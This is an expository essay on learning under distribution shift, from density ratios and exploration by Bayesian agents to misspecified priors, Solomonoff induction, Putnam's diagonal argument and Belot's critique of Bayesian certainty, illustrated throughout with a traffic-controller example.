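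The ratio can also be unbounded even though training could produce every deployment input. Suppose the input is a single measurement that follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in training and 1 in deployment. The ratio is then e^(x − 1/2), which grows without limit as x increases. But we can still limit the deployment error by choosing a cap, applying the bound to inputs with ratios below it, and counting all other inputs as errors. With a training error of 0.1 per cent and a cap of 20, the deployment error is at most about 2.6 per cent, made up of 2 per cent from inputs below the cap and 0.6 per cent from inputs above it.

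### Inputs that training could not produce

If training included no heavy traffic, no value of c works. The controller might be right on every heavy-traffic input or wrong on every one. If half the deployment hours have heavy traffic, its error rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 50 per cent, and more training in light traffic wouldn't narrow that range.

To avoid this, every set of inputs that has positive probability in deployment must also have positive probability in training. This is the same absolute continuity condition that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem required of the learner's measure over whole histories, but here it relates two actual distributions of single inputs. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) connects it with assumptions in other fields, including positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling.

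The main assumption of *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) is absolute continuity for inputs and outcomes together, which is a stronger condition than absolute continuity for inputs alone. If queues of a certain length always cleared in training but sometimes fail to clear in deployment, the combination of input and outcome is new even though the inputs may be familiar.

An input can have probability 0 in training and still be very close to inputs that occurred. Suppose one road feeds two approaches to the junction, so that in training the traffic flow on one approach is always twice the flow on the other. A plot of one flow against the other is then a straight line. Once the shopping centre opens, the flows vary independently and the plot fills an area. The line has no area, so almost every deployment input lies off it and had probability 0 in training. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric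 Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) points out that density ratios don't exist when training and deployment inputs differ in dimension in this way. The engineer can learn about the new inputs only by assuming that the controller treats nearby inputs similarly, and a ratio of frequencies can't supply that assumption.

A low training error also guarantees little about inputs that were possible but rare in training. If heavy traffic filled 0.1 per cent of training hours and fills half of deployment hours, the ratio is 500. A controller with a training error of 0.1 per cent could have been wrong every time it met heavy traffic, so its deployment error could be as high as 50 per cent.

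The engineer can compare deployment inputs with training inputs before learning how the deployment forecasts turned out. Unfamiliar vehicle counts are a warning, but the rule may have changed even if the counts look familiar.

### Actions the learner does not take

So far, the inputs have not depended on what the learner did. If the learner also sets the signals, its choices determine much of what it observes. A policy is a rule that selects an action after each possible history.

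Density ratios apply to actions too. If the controller tried an action in 1 per cent of training steps and takes it at every step in deployment, the ratio for a single step is 100. If it chose the action independently at each training step, the ratio for ten steps in a row is 100^10. Training can therefore include every action many times and still contain almost no evidence about a plan that combines them. No finite ratio exists for an action the controller never tried.

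Leike studies learners that choose an action at each step and receive an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy's value is the expected discounted sum of its future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. He proves in his on-policy theorem that if the learner's predictions merge strongly with the truth while it follows a policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. This follows because a value is an average of quantities between 0 and 1, so the estimated and true values can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the learner's forecast and the true distribution.

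Weak merging gives the same result if the learner's effective horizon stays bounded. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the weight in the learner's discounting. With almost weak merging and a bounded horizon, the estimation error tends to zero only when averaged over time. A Bayesian learner with a countable list of environments that includes the true one merges strongly under any policy it follows, so the result holds without any condition on its horizon.

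The theorem does not cover other policies. Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B. It correctly expects a reward of 0.5 from A. It has never tried B, and it assigns probability 0.4 to B always giving a reward of 1 and probability 0.6 to B always giving 0, so it expects 0.4 from B. If it cares only about the next reward, it takes A. The reward from A gives it no information about B, so it still expects 0.4 from B at the next step and takes A again. After a million steps, its predictions about everything it observes are accurate, but its belief about B has not changed. If B always gives 1, the learner gets 0.5 less than it could at every step.

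A learner that looks further ahead may behave differently, since one trial of B would show whether B pays. Suppose each reward counts γ times as much as the one before it. Taking A forever has the value 0.5. Trying B once, and returning to A if B pays nothing, has the value 0.4 + 0.6 × γ × 0.5, which is greater than 0.5 whenever γ exceeds 1/3. So a moderately patient Bayesian will explore here without special instructions.

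However, patience doesn't help if the learner believes a bad result would be permanent. Suppose it thinks B leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.4 and 0 forever with probability 0.6. The value of trying B is now 0.4 for every γ, so even the most patient learner stays with A.

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved that even a list of all computable environments doesn't solve the problem, as Leike explains. In Orseau's construction, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while exploring leads to a stretch without reward that takes up almost the whole effective horizon. A Bayesian learner that maximises expected reward eventually stops exploring for good, because the expected gain is smaller than the reward it would give up. A second environment behaves identically up to that point but rewards exploration afterwards. In this environment, the learner falls short of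 the best achievable value by 1/2 at every later step.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how strongly a prior can affect an agent's actions. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which assigns prior probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct a prior under which AIXI keeps following that policy as long as it expects a reward above a small threshold ε.

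One construction starts with an ordinary prior over computable environments and adds a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as that prior while the agent follows a chosen policy, but predicts a reward of 0 forever after any departure. The ordinary prior gets a weight of ε relative to the added hypothesis. While the agent follows the policy, the two predict every observation equally well, so their relative weights never change. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent confident that departing means a reward of 0 forever, and it values any departure at less than 0.01. It will therefore keep to a policy that earns 0.02 per step even if another action would earn 1.

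This learner is coherent, and its prior gives every computable environment positive probability. Its predictions about its own policy converge to the truth, by the on-policy theorem. So realizability, which was enough for merging, does not guarantee good decisions.

In Leike's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat of later punishment has no effect and it learns to predict the sequence.

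To reject such priors as artificial, we would need a way to choose the programming language that defines simplicity. For prediction, this choice matters little in the long run, because changing the language adds only a constant to the bound on the number of errors. Leike and Hutter prove that nothing similar holds for AIXI. Leike considers requiring that the language be simple to translate to and from some reference language, but we would still have to choose the reference language.

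Fear of untried actions can also be correct. Like the dogmatic agent, a traffic controller that has never given green to two crossing streams has not observed what happens when it takes the action it avoids. Its record therefore can't show whether its caution is justified. That depends on whether its prior is accurate about the untried action.

### What exploration repairs

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning about dogmatic priors and recommends adding exploration, for example through Thompson sampling. The learner draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then draws again. In the two-action example, it draws the hypothesis that B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 each time, so it takes 2.5 draws on average to try B. Under a dogmatic prior it may take far longer, but the posterior probability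 of the true environment doesn't tend to zero, so the learner keeps drawing that environment.

Leike proves that if the true environment is on the learner's countable list, the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling and the best achievable value tends to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that explores more often when it expects to learn more. For a bounded horizon, Inq's value converges to the best achievable value with probability 1 in every computable environment.

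Trying random actions less and less often may not work. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a learner that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore at those steps only once in total, on average, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

Leike cites a theorem by Orseau and colleagues about agents that seek information instead of reward. Such an agent chooses actions to maximise the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in, measured by the entropy of its posterior. If it plans over a finite horizon and its hypotheses include the true environment, its value estimates converge to the true value for every policy, including policies it does not follow (off-policy learning). In the two-action example, trying B yields 0.97 bits of information and A yields none, so this agent tries B first. Thompson sampling has no such general guarantee,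 because it tries only policies that would be best under some hypothesis.

### When some actions cannot be undone

Exploration risks a permanent loss if B might lead to a reward of 0 forever. Thompson sampling will still try B sooner or later, even though the learner gives that outcome a probability of 0.6. Leike describes two environments in which one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and another leads to 0 forever. The environments differ only in which action leads to which reward. The learner gets no evidence about which environment it is in until it acts, when it is too late to change the outcome.

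The usual standard of success, asymptotic optimality, does not count this loss. It requires only that an agent's value approach the best achievable from its current position. In a trap every action is equally bad, so a trapped agent meets the standard. Leike connects the standard to actual performance by assuming recoverability, which means that after a long stretch of bad actions, switching to the best policy recovers almost all the value. Under this assumption and some conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero.

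Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that the danger is general without such an assumption. Suppose an agent is sure to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and its actual environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

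This is because such an agent has to keep trying everything. If some sequence of actions has at least a fixed small chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent's chance of surviving shrinks towards zero with repeated attempts, as with the constant risk of a break considered earlier. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which here means that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption removes the danger that safe exploration methods need to handle.

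Their theorem doesn't establish when the destruction happens, and "incapacitated" can be misleading because it can describe a desirable restriction. For example, a hardware lock that prevents crossing streams of traffic from getting green lights at the same time makes that disaster inaccessible, as the city wants. But the engineers who install the lock rely on what they already know about collisions. The proposal by Cohen and colleagues also relies on outside knowledge, because it has a mentor explore on the agent's behalf.

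### Exploring with only false hypotheses

The guarantees for Thompson sampling assumed that the learner's candidate models include the true one. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses a learner with two actions and two false models that recommend different actions. If data from each action favour the model that recommends it, the learner eventually settles on one model. Which one depends on chance, and the learner may then take the worse action forever. If data from each action instead count against the model that recommends it, the learner switches between the models indefinitely.

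One of their illustrations is a firm that has to choose a price. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that its first model predicts an average profit of 0.5 per sale at a high price and 0.2 at a low price, while its second predicts 0.1 and 0.6. The true averages are 0.5 and 0.8, with random variation around them. Sales at the high price favour the first model, under which the high price is more profitable, and sales at the low price favour the second, under which the low price is. If the firm happens to charge the high price often enough early on, Thompson sampling may draw the second model less and less often until the firm stops trying the low price and loses an average of 0.3 in profit per sale.

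If the second model had predicted 0.5 and 0.8 and been true, sales at the high price would not have distinguished the two models. The firm would have kept drawing the second model from time to time until sales at the low price confirmed it. When every model is false, the firm can rule out the model that recommends the better price because that model was wrong about the other price.

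## What if the learner's hypotheses leave the shift out?

False hypotheses can also trap a learner that only watches. Suppose it watches coin tosses and considers just two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is always 0.8 and that it is always 0.2. It starts with even odds. A head is four times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so each head multiplies the odds on the first by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. In bits (the base-2 logarithm of the odds), a head adds 2 and a tail subtracts 2.

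For the first 1,000 tosses, the chance of heads is 0.8. About 800 heads and 200 tails come up, which puts the odds for the first hypothesis at 1,200 bits, or 2^1200 to 1. Then someone swaps the coin for one whose chance of heads is 0.2. Each toss now lowers the odds by 1.2 bits on average, so the learner needs about 1,000 more tosses to get back to even odds. Until shortly before then, it gives heads a probability of almost exactly 0.8 on every toss. Around that point, the odds move from 1,000 to 1 for the first hypothesis to 1,000 to 1 against it in only about 17 tosses.

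Anyone looking at the tosses would have noticed the swap long before. If the chance of heads were still 0.8, the probability of 20 or fewer heads in the next 100 tosses would be less than 1 in 10^36. But Bayes' rule only compares the learner's hypotheses with each other. Since the learner treats the tosses as exchangeable, a thousand tosses with mostly heads followed by a thousand with mostly tails leave it with the same odds as the same tosses in shuffled order.

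Longer training makes this worse. After 10,000 tosses of the first coin, the learner would need about 10,000 tosses of the second to recover.

### The cost of one shift

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies learners like this as traders. Before each round, a trader divides its wealth among contracts that each pay out only if a particular outcome occurs. A Bayesian trader that wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible divides that wealth in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes. If two traders put fractions a and b of their wealth on the outcome that occurs, the ratio of their wealths is multiplied by a/b. The logarithm of that ratio therefore tracks the difference in their total log losses, where the log loss of a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

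A learner's regret is its total log loss minus that of some benchmark, usually the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Easley and colleagues compare Bayesians in a market with "no-regret" learners, whose average regret per round tends to zero whatever the outcomes. If a Bayesian's finite list of hypotheses includes the true, unchanging process, its expected regret stays below a constant, and it eventually takes almost all the wealth of any competitor whose regret grows without limit, however slowly. But if the true process is missing from the list, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time, and any no-regret learner drives the Bayesian out of the market.

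If the error is small, the Bayesian can take a long time to lose its share. Suppose the closest hypothesis differs from the truth by ε in total variation distance. Against a competitor with constant regret, the Bayesian can be expected to keep a substantial share for on the order of 1/ε^2 rounds. For an error of 0.01, that may be something like 10,000 rounds.

A single shift can also make regret grow in proportion to time, even when the learner's list includes the processes before and after it. Easley and colleagues prove this with two coins, whose chances of heads are 3/4 and 1/4, swapped two thirds of the way through. The remaining third is too short to reverse the learner's odds between the two coins. Regret here is measured against a trader who knows about the swap in advance. In the example with chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the learner loses 1.2 bits more per toss than this trader after the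 swap, so ten tosses later its wealth has typically fallen behind by a factor of about 4,000.

### Keeping a floor under each hypothesis

Easley and colleagues propose a small change to the update. After each observation, the learner applies Bayes' rule as usual, adds a small amount ε to the weight of each of its K hypotheses, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

new weight = (posterior + ε) / (1 + Kε).

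No hypothesis's probability can then fall much below ε. Suppose ε is 2^−10, or about one in a thousand. In a typical run, the odds against the second coin are at most about 10 bits when the coins are swapped. At 1.2 bits of evidence per toss, the learner needs about nine tosses to bring the odds to even.

Easley and colleagues analyse a version in which ε shrinks as 1/t^2, where t is the number of observations. At toss 1,000 the floor is about 2^−20, and recovery takes about 17 tosses. The table gives the approximate number of tosses each learner needs after the swap to return to even odds.

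| Tosses before the swap | Ordinary Bayesian | Floor of 1/t^2 | Floor of 2^−10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 23 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 34 | 9 |

Easley and colleagues prove that, with the shrinking floor, regret stays below a constant with high probability if the process never shifts. If the process shifts a fixed number of times between listed hypotheses, regret grows only as the logarithm of time.

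The modified update is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian conditioning with a different prior. Adding ε and rescaling is what a Bayesian would do if it believed that, before each toss, there was a probability Kε/(1 + Kε) of someone replacing the coin with one drawn evenly from the list. The floor is therefore a prior over when the coin changes. A constant floor of 2^−10 corresponds to expecting a change about once in every thousand tosses, forever. If the coin never changes, this expectation can increase the learner's log loss by up to about 0.0014 bits per toss. With the shrinking floor, a learner that has seen 1,000 tosses in effect gives a probability of only about 0.001 to the coin ever changing again. Both learners give the change a low probability at the toss where it happens, and the floor only shortens the period in which they are wrong afterwards.

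Easley and colleagues also suggest running a no-regret learner alongside the Bayesian and switching to it permanently if the Bayesian falls far enough behind. This protects a learner whose hypotheses are all false, because its regret against the best fixed strategy then grows only slightly faster than the square root of time. But after a shift, the best fixed strategy may be poor. Over the 2,000 tosses in our example, the ordinary Bayesian's log loss is about 2,640 bits. The best fixed forecast, which always gives heads a probability of one half, has a loss of 2,000 bits, while a forecaster who knew about the swap would have a loss of about 1,440.

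### Where the posterior goes when every hypothesis is false

A floor keeps the listed coins available but can't add a new one. Suppose the learner still considers only 0.8 and 0.2 as possible chances of heads, while the true chance is 0.6 throughout. About 600 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads, so the log odds in favour of 0.8 reach about 400 bits. The learner becomes practically certain, wrongly, that the chance is 0.8, and expects heads on 80 per cent of tosses although only about 60 per cent have been heads so far.

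It chooses 0.8 because that hypothesis is closer to the data in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcomes z have true probabilities q(z) and a hypothesis gives them probabilities p(z), the divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log2 [q(z)/p(z)].

This is the average extra log loss, in bits per observation, from forecasting with p instead of q. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if p gives probability 0 to something that q can produce. If the true chance is 0.6, the divergence is about 0.15 bits for the hypothesis of 0.8 and about 0.55 bits for the hypothesis of 0.2. The log odds between two hypotheses change, on average, by the difference between their divergences, which here is 0.4 bits per toss.

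Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses called the asymptotic carrier. For independent observations from a fixed process, this set contains the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from that process. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, obtained a similar result for such observations when the hypotheses require infinitely many parameters to describe.

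The asymptotic carrier can contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles down within it. A fair coin has this effect on our learner, because a chance of 0.5 is equally far from 0.8 and 0.2. Each toss is equally likely to raise or lower the log odds by 2 bits. After 1,000 tosses, the probability is about 0.92 that the learner is more than 99 per cent sure of one of its two hypotheses. If the tosses continue forever, it will switch from near-certainty of one hypothesis to near-certainty of the other infinitely often, so its confidence is not a sign that it has learned anything.

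Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, prove a result that holds for every sequence of outcomes, including those from a process that changes over time. Under a condition on the prior that any finite list of hypotheses satisfies, the posterior concentrates on hypotheses whose divergence from the observed frequencies over the whole record is close to the smallest available. In the first example, heads remain in the majority over the whole record until about 1,000 tosses after the swap, so 0.8 remains the favoured hypothesis until then.

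The result also allows for ties. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a learner who considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads with probability 1/4 or with probability 3/4. The tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. The learner's odds then move between 3 to 1 and even for as long as the alternation lasts. Neither hypothesis ever gains much, despite the simple pattern, because both assume that tosses are independent.

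Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extends the convergence result to processes in which observations depend on earlier ones. He replaces the divergence of a single observation with the rate at which the divergence of the whole record grows. In his main example, the true process produces zeros and ones, with the ones always in runs of even length. Predicting the next symbol properly requires knowing whether the current run of ones has an odd or even length so far, and the run may have started any number of steps ago. The learner considers only processes whose next symbol depends on some fixed number of previous symbols, so all its hypotheses are false. But hypotheses with longer memories come as close to the truth as we like, so with a suitable prior the learner's predictions for the next symbol still converge to the true probabilities.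 Shalizi's conditions concern the prior and the true process together, and his methods don't yield a guarantee from conditions on the prior alone.

An average of several false hypotheses can predict better than any one of them. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, a learner that gives 0.8 a weight of 2/3 and 0.2 a weight of 1/3 predicts heads with the correct probability. Bayes' rule moves the learner away from these weights. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) analyses a learner that moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian posterior after each observation, and a smaller part each time. Its predictions converge to those of the mixture closest to the truth, which in the coin example is exactly right. This helps against false hypotheses about a stable process. But because the learner reacts less and less to new observations, it would respond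 slowly to a shift late in the record.

### Closeness in training and in deployment

The divergence that shapes the posterior is an average over data from the training process, so it gives no weight to cases that training cannot produce, however much they matter after deployment.

Suppose the controller at the junction gets 95 per cent of its forecasts right in light traffic and 70 per cent in heavy traffic. The learner considers two hypotheses about the controller's accuracy, both false.

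| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy under hypothesis A | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy under hypothesis B | 96% | 96% |
| Divergence of A from the truth, in bits | 0.024 | 0 |
| Divergence of B from the truth, in bits | 0.0017 | 0.55 |

If training contains only light traffic, each forecast adds about 0.022 bits of evidence for hypothesis B over hypothesis A. After 1,000 forecasts, the odds on B are typically around 5 million to 1. The learner then expects 96 per cent accuracy in heavy traffic, where the controller will be right only 70 per cent of the time. Hypothesis A would have predicted this correctly, but the learner has almost ruled it out because it slightly underestimates accuracy in light traffic.

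We could change B's figure for heavy traffic from 96 per cent to 50 or 5 per cent, and the odds after training would be the same. The posterior carries over whatever the closest hypothesis implies about heavy traffic, even though its closeness in light traffic is no evidence for that implication.

### A mixture over all computable processes

One response is to widen the list of hypotheses until it includes every shift that might occur. The most ambitious attempt uses the theory of computation. A process is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each finite string of outcomes to any desired accuracy. A coin whose probability of heads changes from 0.8 to 0.2 after toss 1,000 is computable. So is a controller that works perfectly until a specified date and fails on every rainy Saturday afterwards.

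Every program is a finite text, so there are only countably many computable processes, and a learner can give each a positive prior probability. The resulting mixture dominates every process on the list, so its predictions merge with those of the true process whenever that process is computable.

This learner would cope much better with the swapped coin. Suppose its prior for "0.8 until toss 1,000 and 0.2 afterwards" is smaller than its prior for "0.8 forever" by a factor of 2^30, because the first hypothesis takes longer to describe. When the swap happens, the learner is still wrongly confident in "0.8 forever", but the two hypotheses become equally probable after about 25 more tosses, instead of 1,000.

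Sterkenburg sets out two ways to defend such a learner as universal. One is to claim that nature is computable, which is hard to assess. The other makes no claim about nature and resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed, but that we may be able to show that it succeeds if any method does. People can presumably only predict with methods that a program could carry out, and on every sequence the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any given computable method by at most a constant. On this view, the mixture would be the best possible method even in a world that no program can simulate.

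However, the second defence applies only if the mixture is itself a method that a program could carry out.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no method can meet both requirements. His target was Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which he took to be looking for a universal formal method of inference. Putnam asked that such a method eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it be computable itself. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof:

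1. Take any computable predictor. Given the outcomes so far, it returns a probability that the next outcome will be 1.
2. Before the first outcome, run the predictor. If it gives 1 a probability above one half, let the first outcome be 0. Otherwise, let it be 1.
3. Give the predictor this outcome, run it again, and choose the second outcome by the same rule. Continue in this way forever.
4. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and apply the rule. But the predictor never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern.

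Laplace's rule provides a simple example, in which each outcome is 1 if the rule gives 1 a probability of at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The rule starts by giving 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first outcome is 1. The probability of 1 then rises to 2/3, so the second outcome is 0. This returns the probability to 1/2, so the third outcome is 1. The sequence continues to alternate between 1 and 0. Although this pattern is easy to predict, a learner using Laplace's rule never gives the outcome that comes next a probability above 1/2.

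A more flexible predictor would learn this alternation, but the same construction produces another sequence that defeats it. Similarly, if the city publishes the controller's forecasts and drivers head for the junction whenever it is likely to be clear, they may make the forecasts wrong. This requires the environment to respond to the predictor's output.

The mixture over all computable processes learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. The difficulty is that a program belongs in the mixture only if it returns an answer for every string, and no general procedure can determine which programs do this and which sometimes run forever.

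### Solomonoff's attempted way round

Ray Solomonoff noted in 1964 that the mixture was not computable, and he also proposed other definitions. Leonid Levin later made the approach rigorous. They get around the problem by including every program in the list, even those that may get stuck.

Suppose a machine reads a random string of zeros and ones and writes its output one symbol at a time, never erasing anything. Its output has some probability of beginning with any given string x. If the machine can get stuck after writing x, the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x. Levin's theory calls such an assignment of probabilities a semi-measure. A program can list all machines of this kind because it does not have to check that they keep writing. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other machine on the list when their input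 begins with that machine's code number.

The Solomonoff–Levin probability of x is the probability that a universal machine, given random input, produces output beginning with x. Each input just long enough to produce x contributes 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so strings with short descriptions get a higher probability. A program can compute estimates that never decrease and that converge to this probability, but one can't tell how close they are at any stage. The resulting semi-measure dominates every other semi-measure that a program can approximate in this way, and can itself be approximated in this way, so it seems to escape the diagonal argument.

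But a learner needs predictions, and a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities. If the estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter proved that the predictions can't always be approximated from below, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof, which again constructs a sequence that defeats the predictor.

Suppose a program could approximate the predictor's probabilities from below, with estimates that only rise toward the true values. A program could then build a sequence by adding ones until an estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeds one half, adding a 0, and repeating. An estimate must eventually exceed one half each time, because any finite string followed by endless ones is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The true probability is at least as high as the estimate, so the predictor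 expects a 1 before each of infinitely many zeros. It therefore fails to learn a computable sequence. This is a contradiction, so no program can approximate the predictions from below.

The predictions are still computable in a weaker sense, because a program can produce estimates that converge to them, though each estimate isn't guaranteed to be closer than the last. Counting every predictor of this weaker kind as a possible method doesn't avoid Putnam's argument, which also works at that level if we let the programs look up which programs halt. Sterkenburg notes that moving to still higher levels doesn't help either.

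Anyone using these predictions would also have to decide when to stop improving an estimate and act on it. If a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable and fails on Putnam's sequence. If no program could make the decision, we couldn't build the predictor.

Sterkenburg doubts that the Solomonoff–Levin predictor is even the best compromise between Putnam's two requirements, since one could equally say that it fails both. If we insist on computability, we should conclude that no universal prediction method exists. The plain mixture over computable processes seems preferable if we give computability up, because it is simpler and its probabilities sum to one. The logic seems right to me, but an incomputable ideal could still be useful for proving theorems about what evidence can establish.

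### Why no prior covers every process

The diagonal construction works against any predictor, computable or not. It makes each outcome one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. If no program can run the predictor, perhaps no program can generate the sequence either, but the sequence still exists, and the predictor fails on it at every step. So no learner predicts even the next case well on every sequence.

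A counting argument shows that no prior dominates every process. For each infinite sequence of zeros and ones, some process is certain to produce it. A prior can give probability 1/2 or more to at most two sequences, 1/3 or more to at most three, and so on. It can therefore give positive probability to only countably many sequences, while uncountably many exist. The prior gives each of the others probability 0, so strong merging fails for the process that is certain to produce it.

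Ruling out such rigid processes doesn't help. In an ergodic process, long-run frequencies along almost any single history match the process's probabilities. Shalizi points out that any two different ergodic processes have disjoint supports. For example, coins with different chances of heads have different long-run frequencies. A prior can give positive probability to only countably many disjoint sets, so it can dominate only countably many ergodic processes, but there are uncountably many even if we consider only coins with different chances of heads.

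A wider prior can therefore include more shifts, but it will always leave some out. Whether this matters in practice depends on which ones.

### The choice of programming language

Defenders of universal priors can accept these results and reply that the missing processes are of little interest. The list of computable processes includes any shift that someone can specify in full, with exact probabilities, in a program. Assuming only that the process is computable is much weaker than assuming that a coin never changes. Sterkenburg quotes a textbook by Li and Vitányi, which says that Solomonoff's approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

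Defenders also reply to the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. A program in one universal language can run in another if we put a translator in front of it. The invariance theorem therefore holds that the length of a string's shortest description differs between two languages by at most a constant, the length of a translator. This constant becomes negligible relative to the length of the record as the record grows. If the data come from a computable process, the predictions of learners that use different languages will also converge with probability 1.

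The constant may be very large, though. A 10-kilobyte translator, which is small for software, has 80,000 bits. If switching languages changed the odds between our two coins by that much, it would take about 67,000 tosses at 1.2 bits each to cancel the difference. Sterkenburg stresses that there is no general limit, because for any particular string we can choose two languages whose description lengths differ by as much as we like.

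Even a small constant can determine what a learner predicts about deployment. Suppose that, in an ordinary language, "the controller never errs until the city installs it, and always errs afterwards" takes 30 more bits to describe than "the controller never errs". The prior odds against it are then about a billion to one. As Goodman's example of grue suggests, we could design a language with a short word for "correct until installation and wrong afterwards", in which plain correctness takes 30 bits more, reversing the odds. It would take 60 bits of evidence to cancel the difference between the two priors, but training supplies none. The invariance theorem makes the choice of language harmless only where the data can eventually correct for it.

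Sterkenburg observes that the theory justifies all universal languages equally, because each can learn every computable pattern. The second language is surely absurd, but an argument that another is more natural has to come from outside the theory, and it would look much like an argument for a particular inductive assumption.

A last defence is that the universal prior is an ideal that practical learners should approximate, for instance by limiting the length and running time of the programs they consider. Any such approximation is computable, so it can't learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg reports a dilemma that Neth drew from this in 2023. Defenders answer the objection that the prior is incomputable by pointing to approximations, and the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary by saying that priors based on different languages eventually agree. But two approximations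 may never agree, so defenders can't give both answers.

The ideal also gives little guidance about which approximation to choose. Sterkenburg shows that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of the ideal under some choice of universal language and limits. This includes the learner that considered only coins of 0.8 and 0.2. Sterkenburg recommends examining the assumptions a learner actually makes, which in this case would have shown that neither of its two hypotheses allowed for a swap.

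## Must a coherent learner be certain that it will reach the truth?

The learner that allowed only for coins of 0.8 and 0.2 was certain from the start that it would eventually identify the right one. By Lévy's law, every coherent learner with a countably additive prior has this kind of certainty about any claim that the complete record would settle. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this certainty is a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

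### A learner that keeps changing its mind

Suppose each of a controller's forecasts is independently correct with probability 1/2 until engineers repair a fault, after which every forecast is correct. The learner gives probability 1/2 to "they never repair it" and 1/2 × 1/(s(s + 1)) to "they repair it immediately after case s", for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The question is whether only finitely many errors will ever occur. No finite record settles this, because either endless successes or errors that keep recurring could follow any record.

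An error at case n rules out every earlier repair date. The remaining dates have a total prior probability of 1/(2n) and predict the record exactly as well as "never repaired" does, so the learner's probability that the errors will stop is 1/(n + 1). Successes then raise this probability again, and once a run of successes is well under way, each further success roughly doubles the odds that the errors will stop.

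Suppose the first forecast is wrong, and after that the controller makes an error only when the learner is more than 99 per cent sure that the errors will stop.

| Latest observations | Learner's probability that the errors will stop |
|---|---|
| Error at case 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 successes, up to case 9 | 0.994 |
| Error at case 10 | 0.09 |
| 13 successes, up to case 23 | 0.992 |
| Error at case 24 | 0.04 |
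| 15 successes, up to case 39 | 0.990 |
| Error at case 40 | 0.02 |

After an error at case 1,000, the learner needs 26 successes before it is again more than 99 per cent sure that the errors will stop. After an error at case 1,000,000, it needs 46. Although the errors never stop, the learner reaches this level of confidence infinitely often.

Belot shows that a similar sequence exists for every learner he calls open-minded. A learner is open-minded about a hypothesis if, whatever it has seen so far, some further evidence would bring its probability for the hypothesis to at least one half and some would bring it below one half. To build the sequence, we show the learner evidence that raises the probability to at least one half, then evidence that lowers it below one half, and repeat. Belot credits this "bait and switch" to a 1989 paper by the philosophers Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour.

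A learner that is not open-minded can avoid the swings, but after some finite record, its probability that the errors will stop stays on one side of one half, whatever it observes next. If that probability stays above one half, the learner is wrong about every continuation in which the errors don't stop, and if it stays below, about every continuation in which they do. Every learner therefore fails on infinitely many sequences, and every finite record is the beginning of at least one of them.

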